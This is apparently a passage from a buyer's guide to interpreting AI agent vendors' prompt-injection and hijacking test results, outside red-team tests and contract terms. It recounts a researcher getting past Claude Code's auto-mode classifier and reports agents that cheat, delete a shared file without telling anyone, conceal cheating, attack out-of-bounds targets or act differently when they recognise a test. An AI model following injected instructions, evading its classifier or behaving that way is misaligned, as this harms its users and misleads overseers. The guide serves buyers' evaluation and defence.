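He et al. studied training, but repeated attacks can also distort a comparison between agents. Suppose a test has 1,000 attacks, of which 900 are rewordings of one trick and the other 100 are split evenly among 10 other tricks. Agent A resists the common trick and falls for all the others, so its failure rate is 10%. Agent B falls only for the common trick, so its failure rate is 90%. If the tester counted each trick once, A would fail on 10 of 11 and B on one of 11. Both results are correct, but an attacker who can choose a trick will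 have far more options against A.

Removing duplicate attacks helps only if the tester compares how they work as well as how they are worded. Buyers can ask how many distinct techniques a test covered and what the failure rate was for each.

Vendors can also mean different things by "adaptive". According to He and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often use it for an attacker who knows how the defence works, while security specialists mean one who keeps revising an attack after seeing the agent's responses. Two vendors could both truthfully report testing against "adaptive attackers" even if only one let the attacker learn from failure. When He's team tested its own hardened agents, off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, while attackers who kept revising their attacks for about 250 tries hijacked the agents in up to 10% of tasks. Part of that gap arose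 because the team chose the second test's tasks from known weak spots.

### Old tests and old attacks

When a vendor retires a test, buyers can no longer use it to track that vendor's results over time. Anthropic retired Gray Swan's older Agent Red Teaming benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) cites the saturation of commonly used robustness tests as one reason for building a stronger attacker.

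Anthropic ran Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the same attacks, so a buyer can fairly compare their rates of 5.5% and 2.0%. Comparing Opus 5's rate with the 21.7% for Opus 4.6 within 100 attempts on that older benchmark doesn't measure Anthropic's progress, because the attacks, scenarios and number of attempts all changed.

Attacks chosen because they beat an older model will make its successor look better than it is. Suppose 5% of all possible attacks work on the old model and 5% work on the new one, but not the same 5%. If a tester collects 100 attacks that beat the old model and tries them on both, the old model will fail every time and the new one perhaps five times. The new model will seem 20 times as safe, even though the two are equally safe.

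In one of its jailbreak tests for Astra, OpenAI told automated attackers to write prompts that would beat past GPT models, and it says lower scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were therefore to be expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training, which guards against Astra simply having learned the attacks but doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage. To measure progress fairly, a tester needs attacks that nobody selected for beating any of the models being compared.

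### A checklist for comparing two rates

- Do both figures count failures? If one is a robustness score, subtract it from 1 (or from 100%).
- Do they cover the same surface and the same harmful actions?
- Did both attackers get the same number of attempts, and do both rates use the same count: per attempt, per scenario or within a set number of attempts?
- Did both agents face the same version of the same attacks, and how many distinct techniques did those include?
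- Did either agent train against the attacker, or did the tester choose attacks that had already beaten one of them?
- Were safeguards on for both, and will the buyer's own setup include them?
- What counted as a success, and does the judge make similar errors on both models?
- Could one or two scenarios account for the gap?
- If the tests differ, which agent does the difference favour? The comparison may still hold if it favours the agent with the worse rate.

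## Checking vendor results against outside tests

Buyers can also check a vendor's figures against outside tests, though these can disagree with each other. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test in which an outside firm tried 720 times to hijack Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and never succeeded. Less than three weeks later, a researcher reported succeeding in 10 of 15 runs.

### Claude Code's auto mode

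Claude Code can ask its user to approve risky actions, or it can run in auto mode, where a classifier decides whether to allow them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on 7 August that auto mode would become the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans a week later. Enterprise customers still had to switch it on.

Anthropic commissioned a firm called Trajectory Labs to test its agent. The firm ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, and the results for Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 were the same. 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's Codex, which ran GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar automatic reviewer.

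The zero success rate with auto mode is weaker evidence for auto mode than it appears, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with no safeguards. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, which left almost nothing for auto mode to block. Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and none of the models in the published results was tested by an attacker who had studied that particular model. The test is good evidence that newer Claude models resist attacks written for an older one.

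Anthropic's announcement also included a less favorable result. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that had got past the classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic never saw. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed these attacks to find the classifier's weak points, so Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use. Still, a buyer who saw both the 7% and the zero would have had reason to expect that a determined person could get past the classifier.

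The security researcher Johann Rehberger did so on 26 August, with an attack outside the 72 scenarios. He tried three variants against Opus 5 in auto mode, five times each. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports three, three and four successes. Rehberger described his results as "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive", according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

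### Why both results can be true

If all 720 failed attempts were independent, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the true attack success rate at about 0.4%. If only the 72 scenarios were independent, the upper bound is about 4%. Neither bound covers new kinds of attack, such as Rehberger's.

Rehberger's rate is uncertain too. Ten successes in 15 runs is 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 38% to 88%, assuming the three variants are equally effective. For a variant that worked three times out of five, the interval is about 15% to 95%. Fifteen runs are enough to show that the attack works but far too few to measure how reliably. The 67% applies only to an attack that an expert designed to succeed, so it is not Claude Code's failure rate.

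If Trajectory Labs had included Rehberger's attack as a 73rd scenario and it had worked in seven of ten attempts, the overall attack success rate would have been seven in 730, or about 1%. Most buyers would have considered that excellent, but an attacker who knew about the weakness could have used that attack every time.

Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called auto mode "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier" and said it was not a security guarantee. Crosley thinks this answer was honest but that Anthropic should never have marketed the zero figure as a property of the product. Rehberger thought Anthropic sent mixed messages with the figure and the reply.

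The announcement said that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic's staff had been more confident. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic saying "we've pretty much mitigated every attack" and a colleague joking that the post should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta", a reference to Willison's own phrase. Buyers should rely on the more cautious statement, because Anthropic returned to it when somebody got past the classifier.

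In early August, Willison wanted to believe the result but asked for more independent confirmation. After Rehberger's report, he concluded in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker. He also highlighted a finding that no attack success rate would capture. In a few runs, Claude noticed that something had gone wrong and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked Claude's command.

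Both results are now out of date. Trajectory Labs tested version 2.1.205 of Claude Code, and by 2 September Anthropic had released version 2.1.259 and narrowed what auto mode approves by itself. Anthropic didn't claim in the release notes that the changes would have stopped Rehberger. In October it said it would extend auto mode to most of its other Claude apps, but noted that the August data applied only to Claude Code, so buyers can't assume the zero result holds for those other apps.

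### Auto mode compared with people

For many users, the alternative to auto mode is approving actions themselves, and Claude Code's users approve 97% of the requests they see. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused. Auto mode would have blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

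People caught only six dangerous commands that auto mode would have allowed. Adding a person's approval to auto mode would therefore have raised the number caught from 937 to 943, and both would have missed the remaining 110. People also became less likely to refuse dangerous commands as a session went on, refusing about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers risked nothing of their own in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their employer's database. The comparison was also an easy test for auto mode because the command was clearly dangerous, yet Willison pointed out that auto mode still missed 11%. He accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he worries more about hidden instructions than about accidents.

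Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have been doing different work. Even so, the evidence is fairly strong that auto mode is safer than manual approval by an ordinary user in a hurry, though much weaker that it can withstand attacks by someone like Rehberger.

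### Who pays the tester

Because the scenarios in Trajectory Labs' test were secret, Anthropic could not train its models on them. Anthropic could still have withheld a bad result, which is the main weakness of commissioned tests even when the tester is honest. It deserves some credit for publishing Apollo's 7% result alongside the 0% result.

There is more reason for caution about the comparison with Codex. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic reviewer the week before Anthropic's announcement, so the 5.83% may already have been out of date when it was published. Trajectory Labs also connected both agents to the browser with its own software, which left out the protections in each company's browser extension.

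The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* says outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, add an independent method, and bring in expertise. A developer can buy expertise without much loss of quality, but confirmation of its claims is less convincing from a tester it pays. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, judged the external reviews of leading developers "far from independent" in its *AI Safety Index* (2025). Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five leading developers still sometimes lacked independent audits.

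Buyers should ask who paid for any outside test, what else the tester sells, whether the developer helped, and whether the test items are secret. One bad answer doesn't make a result worthless. Developers often have to help, for example, because only they can give a tester access to an unreleased model or switch off its safeguards.

### Gray Swan's competitions and tracker

The 2025 competition that Dziemian and colleagues described is now mainly of historical interest, because newer models have replaced the ones it tested. Some of the companies whose models were tested also collaborated with Gray Swan, and the contestants almost certainly knew the scenarios. The competition is still useful because hundreds of strangers tried their own ideas, which a single firm's test cannot match.

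Gray Swan has since enlarged its competitions. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an indirect prompt injection contest in October offered $300,000 in prizes, compared with $40,000 in 2025. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes. Sponsorship gives these companies an early look at attacks on their products, which is good for security but makes the contest less of an outside check. The public contests use models with guardrails on. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, where the guardrails are sometimes off and participants sign confidentiality agreements.

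How well a competition tests agents depends on who takes part. The best performer in Gray Swan's original arena, which opened in 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking agents takes more technical skill than tricking chatbots did, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of capable people has shrunk. A falling success rate in such contests could mean that agents have improved, that fewer good attackers took part, or both.

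In December 2026 Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks and had reports on 78 models within days. Gray Swan writes the tests itself, keeps the items private and says it publishes every result. Publishing every result prevents developers from suppressing bad scores, which is one of the main problems with commissioned tests. But because the items are private, outsiders can't check whether a scenario was fair.

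One of the benchmarks measures how often agents cheat when nobody is attacking them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

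OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may cheat only slightly less often than Gemini 4 Neon, but it clearly cheats far less often than Grok 4.7.

A model that rarely cheats may still be easy to hijack, and vice versa. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places for cheating, but Google's newest models were among the strongest on the tracker's indirect injection benchmark. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst of the models Faisal mentions, with a 94.3% success rate for attackers who had 15 attempts.

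Gray Swan says it pays for the tracker itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to developers, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use it to test models before release. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* promises these customers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". Gray Swan is also developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia. In December it added a credit to Meta on the cheating test, so a buyer comparing Meta's models on that test should find out what Meta contributed.

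The scores show no sign that Gray Swan is protecting its customers or partners. Google, a customer, has the worst published cheating score, and almost every persistent attacker succeeded against the model from Nvidia, a partner. The conflict of interest could still affect subtler choices, such as which behaviours count as cheating, and nobody could detect that from a ranking.

### PromptArmor's FrontierBreach

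PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* resembles enterprise use of agents more closely than most tests do. PromptArmor, a security company that deals with AI vendor risk, took tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's public collection of professional tasks, and inserted attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in real products. In one kind of task, the agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy, while the attacker tries to steal data, install ransomware or manipulate a system.

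Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of test cases across the original 21 models. These are some of the individual results, with PromptArmor's 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% ± 5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
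| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% ± 4.0 |

The intervals may be too narrow. Every percentage on the leaderboard fits a total of 210, and PromptArmor labels the results "k=5". That could mean 42 test cases with five runs each, or 210 cases with five attempts at each. The intervals are about as wide as they would be for 200 independent trials. If there were only 42 different cases, the results are weaker evidence about new tasks than the intervals suggest, for the same reason that 720 attempts on 72 scenarios are. A buyer who plans to rely on a small gap should ask PromptArmor how many different cases it used.

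PromptArmor ran all the models at medium reasoning effort, which may not be the buyer's setting. Its incentives also differ from those of a firm hired by a developer, because it sells protection against AI risks and benefits when agents look vulnerable. It lists its high success rates against leading models first among the benchmark's advantages. This gives buyers reason to ask how PromptArmor selected the attacks, whether any developer helped or paid, and whether the attacks are private, though not to doubt the counts. The underlying GDPval tasks are public, so a model may have seen them in training.

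Outside tests are most useful where they agree despite different designs and incentives. Trajectory Labs, Gray Swan and PromptArmor all found GPT-5.6 Sol considerably easier to hijack than Opus 5, which makes that finding hard to dismiss. The tests don't establish whether Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra is harder to hijack. Opus 5 appears to have done better on Gray Swan's attacks, while Astra did slightly better on PromptArmor's, though the intervals there overlap.

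### Government institutes

Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which sells nothing to developers. It depends on developers for access to models before release, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them, but it has still published unwelcome results. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a July test cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most did not admit it when asked.

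UK AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra are a useful corrective to OpenAI's. In OpenAI's workplace tests, Astra misbehaved far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked the model to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and watched whether it would attack out-of-bounds targets, including by tampering with software that other people rely on. In that test, Astra attacked such targets more often than Sol or GPT-5.5.

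Both findings can be true, because a model can be more careful with a sales database than in a hacking exercise. AISI turned off Astra's cybersecurity classifiers for its test to see what the model would attempt if nothing stopped it. Language models simulated the whole environment, so Astra harmed nobody. A company that wants an agent for security testing should take this result seriously, but a buyer of a purchasing assistant can give it little weight.

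AISI had good reason to simulate everything. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents had taken unauthorized actions online during a British safety evaluation. Simulation makes such tests safe, but it may also make them easier for a model to recognize.

Government testers also publish tests that anyone can run. UK AISI's *CodeIPI* has 45 coding tasks, 35 with a hidden instruction and 10 without, so it measures false alarms as well as hijacks. Developers can train on it, as they can on any public test, and even a perfect score on the 35 attacks would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9%.

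| Test | Who pays | What the tester sells | Developers' part | Are the items secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs on auto mode | Anthropic | Evaluations such as this one | Anthropic commissioned and published it | Yes, from Anthropic |
| Gray Swan's October 2026 contest | Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsor the prizes | Evaluations for developers | They sponsor it | No, contestants see the scenarios |
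| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Gray Swan, by its own account | Evaluations for developers | Credit to Meta on one test; Nvidia is helping with new ones | Yes |
| FrontierBreach | A question for PromptArmor | AI security services | OpenAI created the underlying tasks | Underlying tasks are public |
| AISI on GPT-6 Astra | British government | Nothing | Access before release, with classifiers off | Language models simulate the scenarios |
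| CodeIPI | British government | Nothing | None needed to run it | No |

### When a model recognizes the test

Keeping test items secret stops a model from learning the answers in advance, but the model may still detect that it is being tested. An inbox with only six emails, all from the same week and one of them very strange, doesn't look real. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its measured failure rate will be too low, whoever runs the test.

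Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1% of tasks that it recognizes as tests and in 5% of all others. If it recognizes 80% of the test scenarios, testers will measure a rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5%, or 1.8%. In real work, it will act harmfully in 5% of tasks if it never mistakes an ordinary task for a test. Running more scenarios would make the 1.8% estimate more precise but wouldn't close the gap with the 5% rate.

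There is evidence that models recognize tests. According to the essay *where we are on evaluation awareness*, researchers who examined the internal workings of an earlier Mythos model found it adjusting its behaviour in tests without any sign of this in its written reasoning. Buyers therefore can't reliably rule out this problem by reading an agent's reasoning. Meta's Muse Spark, by contrast, named Apollo and METR in its reasoning during Apollo's tests and called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning staged temptations to misbehave.

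This was METR's main concern about the alignment tests in Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6. METR rated its agreement as "Uncertain" on the claim that the model could not be hiding harmful goals. It had far more access than any buyer will get, which suggests that better access alone won't solve the problem.

Training may make models better at spotting tests. A speaker in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers removed every training example that mentioned being in a test. The model still mentioned tests more often as training went on. The same thing happened when Anthropic trained Opus 4.5, so the speaker expects it at any company that trains models by reinforcement learning. If so, comparing an old model with a new one may partly measure how much better the new one is at spotting tests.

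*Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* describes a way to find the internal activity associated with test awareness and turn it up or down. This significantly changed how safely several open reasoning models behaved, and the change differed from model to model. Two vendors' agents could therefore get equal scores on a fair test but behave differently at work. A model could even behave worse in a test if it concludes that its actions there have no real consequences. That may explain some of Astra's behaviour in AISI's simulations, but a model that attacks whatever it believes to be simulated will eventually mistake a real system for a simulated one.

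Test recognition probably distorts measured hijacking rates less than measured rates of unprompted misbehaviour. Owners want an agent to treat a strange email with suspicion, even if it does so because the email looks like a test. Hijacking tests can still understate the risk if their emails look more suspicious than a careful attacker's would. With unprompted failures, such as cheating or getting around a blocked command, an agent may behave well only because it treats the situation as a test.

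Records of real work are the best check on whether an agent behaves differently in tests, because the agent has less reason to think it is being tested. OpenAI's simulation of Astra on 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks is a partial check, since a model may also notice a replay. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions used records of agents' actual work for customers. Such records are still incomplete, because nobody knows how many failures went unflagged, and only the company that holds the records can count the failures in them.

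## Asking vendors for evidence and writing it into contracts

Buyers have the best chance of getting missing results before they sign, while the vendor still wants the sale. Before signing, they need to list their planned agents, look up what is already public, ask vendors for the rest, and write the answers that matter into the contract.

### Listing the agents and looking up their rates

VentureBeat advises security teams to start by listing every agent they run or plan to run, with its surface. The list should also record what data the agent can read, what it can do without approval, and which model and safeguards it uses, because a published rate applies only to one combination of these. Here is how part of such a list might look, using results described earlier:

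| Planned agent | Reads and can do | Model and safeguards | Closest published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code for the engineers | Reads outside code; edits files and runs commands | Claude Opus 5, auto mode on | 0 of 720 attempts in one outside test, 10 of 15 runs in another |
| Another vendor's browser agent | Reads any web page; fills in forms | Opus 5 through the API, without Anthropic's safeguards | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios |
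| Purchasing assistant | Reads supplier emails and contracts; sends mail | GPT-6 Astra with the vendor's own safeguards | None, since OpenAI's email tests covered only its own dots agents |

The purchasing assistant is untested, so its failure rate is unknown. The buyer shouldn't assume that the rate is zero, or that the vendor is hiding a serious problem. Published rates for other agents vary so widely that they give little idea of what to expect. Until the buyer knows more, it should give an untested agent only the permissions it would be willing to let an attacker use.

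Published ratings can help buyers shortlist agents. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) scores 100 agents on how easily someone could compromise them, how much damage that could do, and how good their defences are. These scores don't replace an attack success rate, but the separate damage score is useful because vendors' own figures usually leave out damage.

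### Ten questions to send

The usual security questionnaires won't fill the gaps. Many companies send vendors the SIG or the CAIQ, two standard forms on information security. *AI Vendor Security Questionnaire* (Nakash, 2026) warns that these may not fully cover the risks of AI products, such as how far an agent can act on its own. Questions written for AI can also be too easy to answer. IronCore Labs, a security company, suggests asking vendors how they prevent prompt injection, but a vendor can answer truthfully by describing a filter without saying how often attacks get past it.

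These ten questions ask for results:

| Question | Good answer | Weak answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which product, model and version did you test, and when? | Exact versions and dates that match the order form | The model family only | "We always use the latest models" |
| 2. Which surfaces and harmful actions did you test? | A result for each surface we will use, and the harms counted | One combined rate | "Our testing is comprehensive" |
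| 3. Who attacked the agent? | People or software that revised their attacks against this version, and whether the model had trained against them | A fixed list of known attacks, described as such | "Thousands of hours of expert red-teaming" |
| 4. How many scenarios and attempts were there, and how many attacks succeeded? | Raw counts | A percentage without counts | "More than 99% effective" |
| 5. What were the results with safeguards on and off, and which safeguards will we get? | Both results, and a list of what we must switch on | The protected result only | "We have several layers of defence" |
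| 6. How often does the agent do harm when nobody attacks it? | A rate for each type of harm, with the tasks described | The developer's result for the model alone | "The user is always in control" |
| 7. What got worse since the last version? | Old and new results on the same tests | "Nothing significant", without figures | "Every release is our safest yet" |
| 8. Who outside the company tested it? | Names, who paid, what they could see, and the full report under confidentiality | A short letter from the tester | A SOC 2 certificate |
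| 9. Which results have you not published? | A list, with reasons and terms for seeing them | "Some results are confidential" | A link to the company's security page |
| 10. What would make these results invalid? | Specific changes that trigger a new test | A yearly retest, whatever has changed | "We test continuously" |

A vendor that admits it hasn't tested something has given a weak but direct answer, because the buyer now knows what is missing.

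Vendors often evade question 3 by describing their effort, because effort is easy to report. The system card for the original GPT-5 described more than 5,000 hours of red-teaming by over 400 outside testers, according to VentureBeat.

If the agent will exchange messages with strangers, the buyer should also ask whether the attacker in the vendor's tests could reply to the agent. VentureBeat reports that jailbreaks by the testing company Promptfoo against GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline but 78.5% in conversations of several turns.

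Question 6 is easy to forget because most published tests of agents involve an attacker. Gray Swan's *5 Questions to Ask on Your Next AI Security Vendor Call* includes a question about agents that go wrong on their own. Gray Swan is itself a security supplier and wrote the list for companies choosing one, but the question is just as useful to ask an agent vendor.

Question 10 is based on VentureBeat's suggestion that buyers ask every vendor under what conditions its safety argument would no longer hold. Anthropic listed such conditions in its February 2026 report on sabotage risks, including a model scoring above 60% on a test of carrying out suspicious tasks without alerting a monitor.

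VentureBeat also recommends that any request for proposals require the vendor to have tested the model with an attacker that rewrites its attacks, and to have had someone outside the company try to break it. Both requirements are sensible, but a vendor could meet them even if half the attacks had succeeded, so buyers should ask for the results too.

### When the vendor forwards someone else's system card

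A vendor that builds on another company's model may answer all ten questions by attaching the developer's system card. The card is a reasonable start if it covers the right version and surface, but it leaves out whatever the vendor added.

Vendors have a fair excuse for part of this gap. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, drafted a contract clause on AI and asked for comments. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government contractors, wrote in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that companies building on someone else's model can't see how the developer tests it internally, and that the big developers neither negotiate their standard terms nor write attestations for individual customers. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026)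 reports that Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold the platform responsible for everything those models do.

This excuse doesn't apply to the finished agent. The Coalition accepts that its members can document how they configured their prompts, how they checked the data retrieval system, and what sample outputs looked like. A company that can do that can also test its agent without seeing inside the model, by putting hidden instructions in a test inbox and counting how often the agent follows them.

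The buyer can therefore take the model's failure rate from the developer's card, preferably the rate measured with safeguards off, and ask the vendor about everything else. The vendor should know which of the developer's safeguards are on and what safeguards it has added. The Frontier Model Forum lists measures for companies that deploy agents, including sandboxing, minimal access, checks on inputs and outputs, and audit logs. Even a vendor that has never measured a failure rate should be able to say which of these it uses.

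The buyer should then ask for a small test of the finished agent. If no attack succeeds in 60 varied scenarios, the rule of three suggests that the failure rate in similar scenarios is probably below 5%. This is modest evidence, but it applies to the product the buyer would actually use. If the vendor refuses, the buyer should treat the agent as untested and the developer's figure as only a rough guide.

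### Scoring the answers

A poorly designed scoring rule can lower the score of the vendor that answered most fully. Suppose a buyer is comparing four vendors of browser agents. Each vendor starts at 100, and the buyer subtracts the highest failure rate that vendor disclosed, in percentage points. Vendor A's rates are the ones Anthropic published for Opus 4.8 in May, and the other vendors' rates are invented.

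| Vendor | What it disclosed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 31.5% with safeguards off, 0.5% with them on, full details | 68.5 |
| B | 0.5% with safeguards on, almost no details | 99.5 |
| C | Nothing | 100 |
| D | 30% in its only configuration, full details | 70 |

Vendor C ranks first because it withheld results. Vendor A ranks last, below Vendor D, although in the configuration the buyer would get, attacks succeed 60 times as often against D's agent as against A's. If A had withheld its attack success rate with safeguards off, it would have scored 99.5.

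A better rule is to judge the quality of the evidence separately from the test results. For each of the ten questions, the buyer gives two points for a good answer, one for a weak answer and none for an evasive answer or no answer. Points depend on how complete the answer is, so a vendor doesn't lose any by reporting a bad result. The buyer then compares failure rates, but only for the configuration on offer and only where the tests are comparable, and treats any missing rate as unknown.

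Nakash recommends that scores lead to one of four decisions: approve, approve with conditions, pilot or decline. The four vendors might come out like this:

| Vendor | Evidence, out of 20 | Rate in the configuration on offer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 0.5% | Pilot, with the buyer's own test |
| B | 6 | 0.5%, details missing | Pilot only if it supplies the details |
| C | 0 | Unknown | Decline, unless it answers or allows a full test |
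| D | 18 | 30% | Decline, or use only where a hijack could do little harm |

The buyer shouldn't add the two columns together. If it did, D could make up for a dangerous agent with excellent paperwork.

Buyers also need a policy for failures that a vendor volunteers, such as Anthropic's account of an early version of Opus 5 guessing passwords. It is fairest to ask every other vendor about the same behaviour before counting it against the vendor that disclosed it. Small vendors deserve some leniency about presentation, and a page of raw counts should receive the same score as a 200-page system card.

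No scoring rule can stop a vendor from inventing good answers. Nakash also notes that answers are claims made on one day about a product that changes weekly. Both are reasons to write the answers into the contract.

### Terms for the contract

Many companies still use agents under contracts written for passive, predictable software, according to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026). GSA's AI contract clause is a public example of newer terms. It became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026 and expressly covers agents, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It also overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking. The clause mainly protects government data, so a buyer that wants hijacking rates should ask for them by name in its own contract.

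The contract should first specify the model and version, the surfaces, and the safeguards that will be on. VentureBeat advises buyers to get written confirmation of which published rate applies to their setup. The vendor's answers to the ten questions can go in an annex, with a promise that they were accurate and complete on the date given.

Vendors will accept that promise more readily than a guaranteed failure rate. TermScout's *What Buyers Actually Want to Know About Your AI Terms* describes a typical vendor as disclaiming nearly all warranties, and ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026) lists accuracy warranties among the terms still in dispute. A guarantee that fewer than 1% of attacks will succeed would also be hard to enforce, because the rate depends on the attacker. Whether a safeguard is on is a matter of fact, and the vendor controls it.

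Buyers need notice of model changes because a new model can make every answer in the annex obsolete. GSA's clause requires a vendor that replaces a model to use reasonable efforts to give the government access to the new model while the old one still works, for at least 30 days if the new version is major and 15 if it is minor. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, the technology writer Law Zava (2026) recommends that private buyers copy this structure, but notes that "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee.

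The clause also covers changes that materially weaken an agent's guardrails or performance, even if the model keeps its name. The vendor must report such a change within seven days of identifying it. The buyer therefore learns of the change only after it has happened, and a vendor that doesn't retest its agent may never identify it. A buyer can address this by requiring the vendor to repeat the annexed tests after every model update and send the results.

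Vendors that depend on another company's model resist firm deadlines for announcing model changes. GSA's June draft required 30 days' warning of any planned material change. The Coalition objected that its members often learn of changes only when the developer publishes release notes. The final clause allows for this when another company retires a model. The vendor then has five business days to pass on the developer's notice and must make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available.

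That can still leave enough time for testing. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. A vendor that took all five business days would have left its customers 54 days. Zava noticed that OpenAI planned to shut down its Evals tools, which customers use to test models, on the same day. Buyers should check the retirement dates of their testing tools as well as their models.

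The right to test is worth having even if the vendor's own results are good. GSA's clause lets the government run automated benchmarks on the system as its staff use it, and requires the vendor to make best efforts to provide the means to do so. Under the June draft, the government didn't have to reveal its benchmarks in advance, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). Private buyers should also keep their tests secret.

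Buyers should also agree in advance on what happens if the agent fails. The final GSA clause lets the government suspend use of a model at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). But some of its grounds for testing are vague. One is "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told FedScoop that she didn't know exactly what that means (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). A private contract can avoid arguments over vague terms by stating the test, the pass mark, and the buyer's right to stop paying until the agent passes.

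GSA requires vendors to report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. Its June draft set a similar deadline for security incidents and required vendors to send daily updates and keep logs for 90 days. A private buyer should define an incident to include any successful hijacking. A clause that covers only data breaches wouldn't apply if an agent followed instructions hidden in a supplier's text and recommended that supplier, because no data would have leaked.

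The buyer will need logs to prove that a hijacking happened. GSA's clause requires a summary of the steps an agent took and the sources it used, as far as the system records them. Zava suggests retrieving one of these summaries during a pilot to see what is missing.

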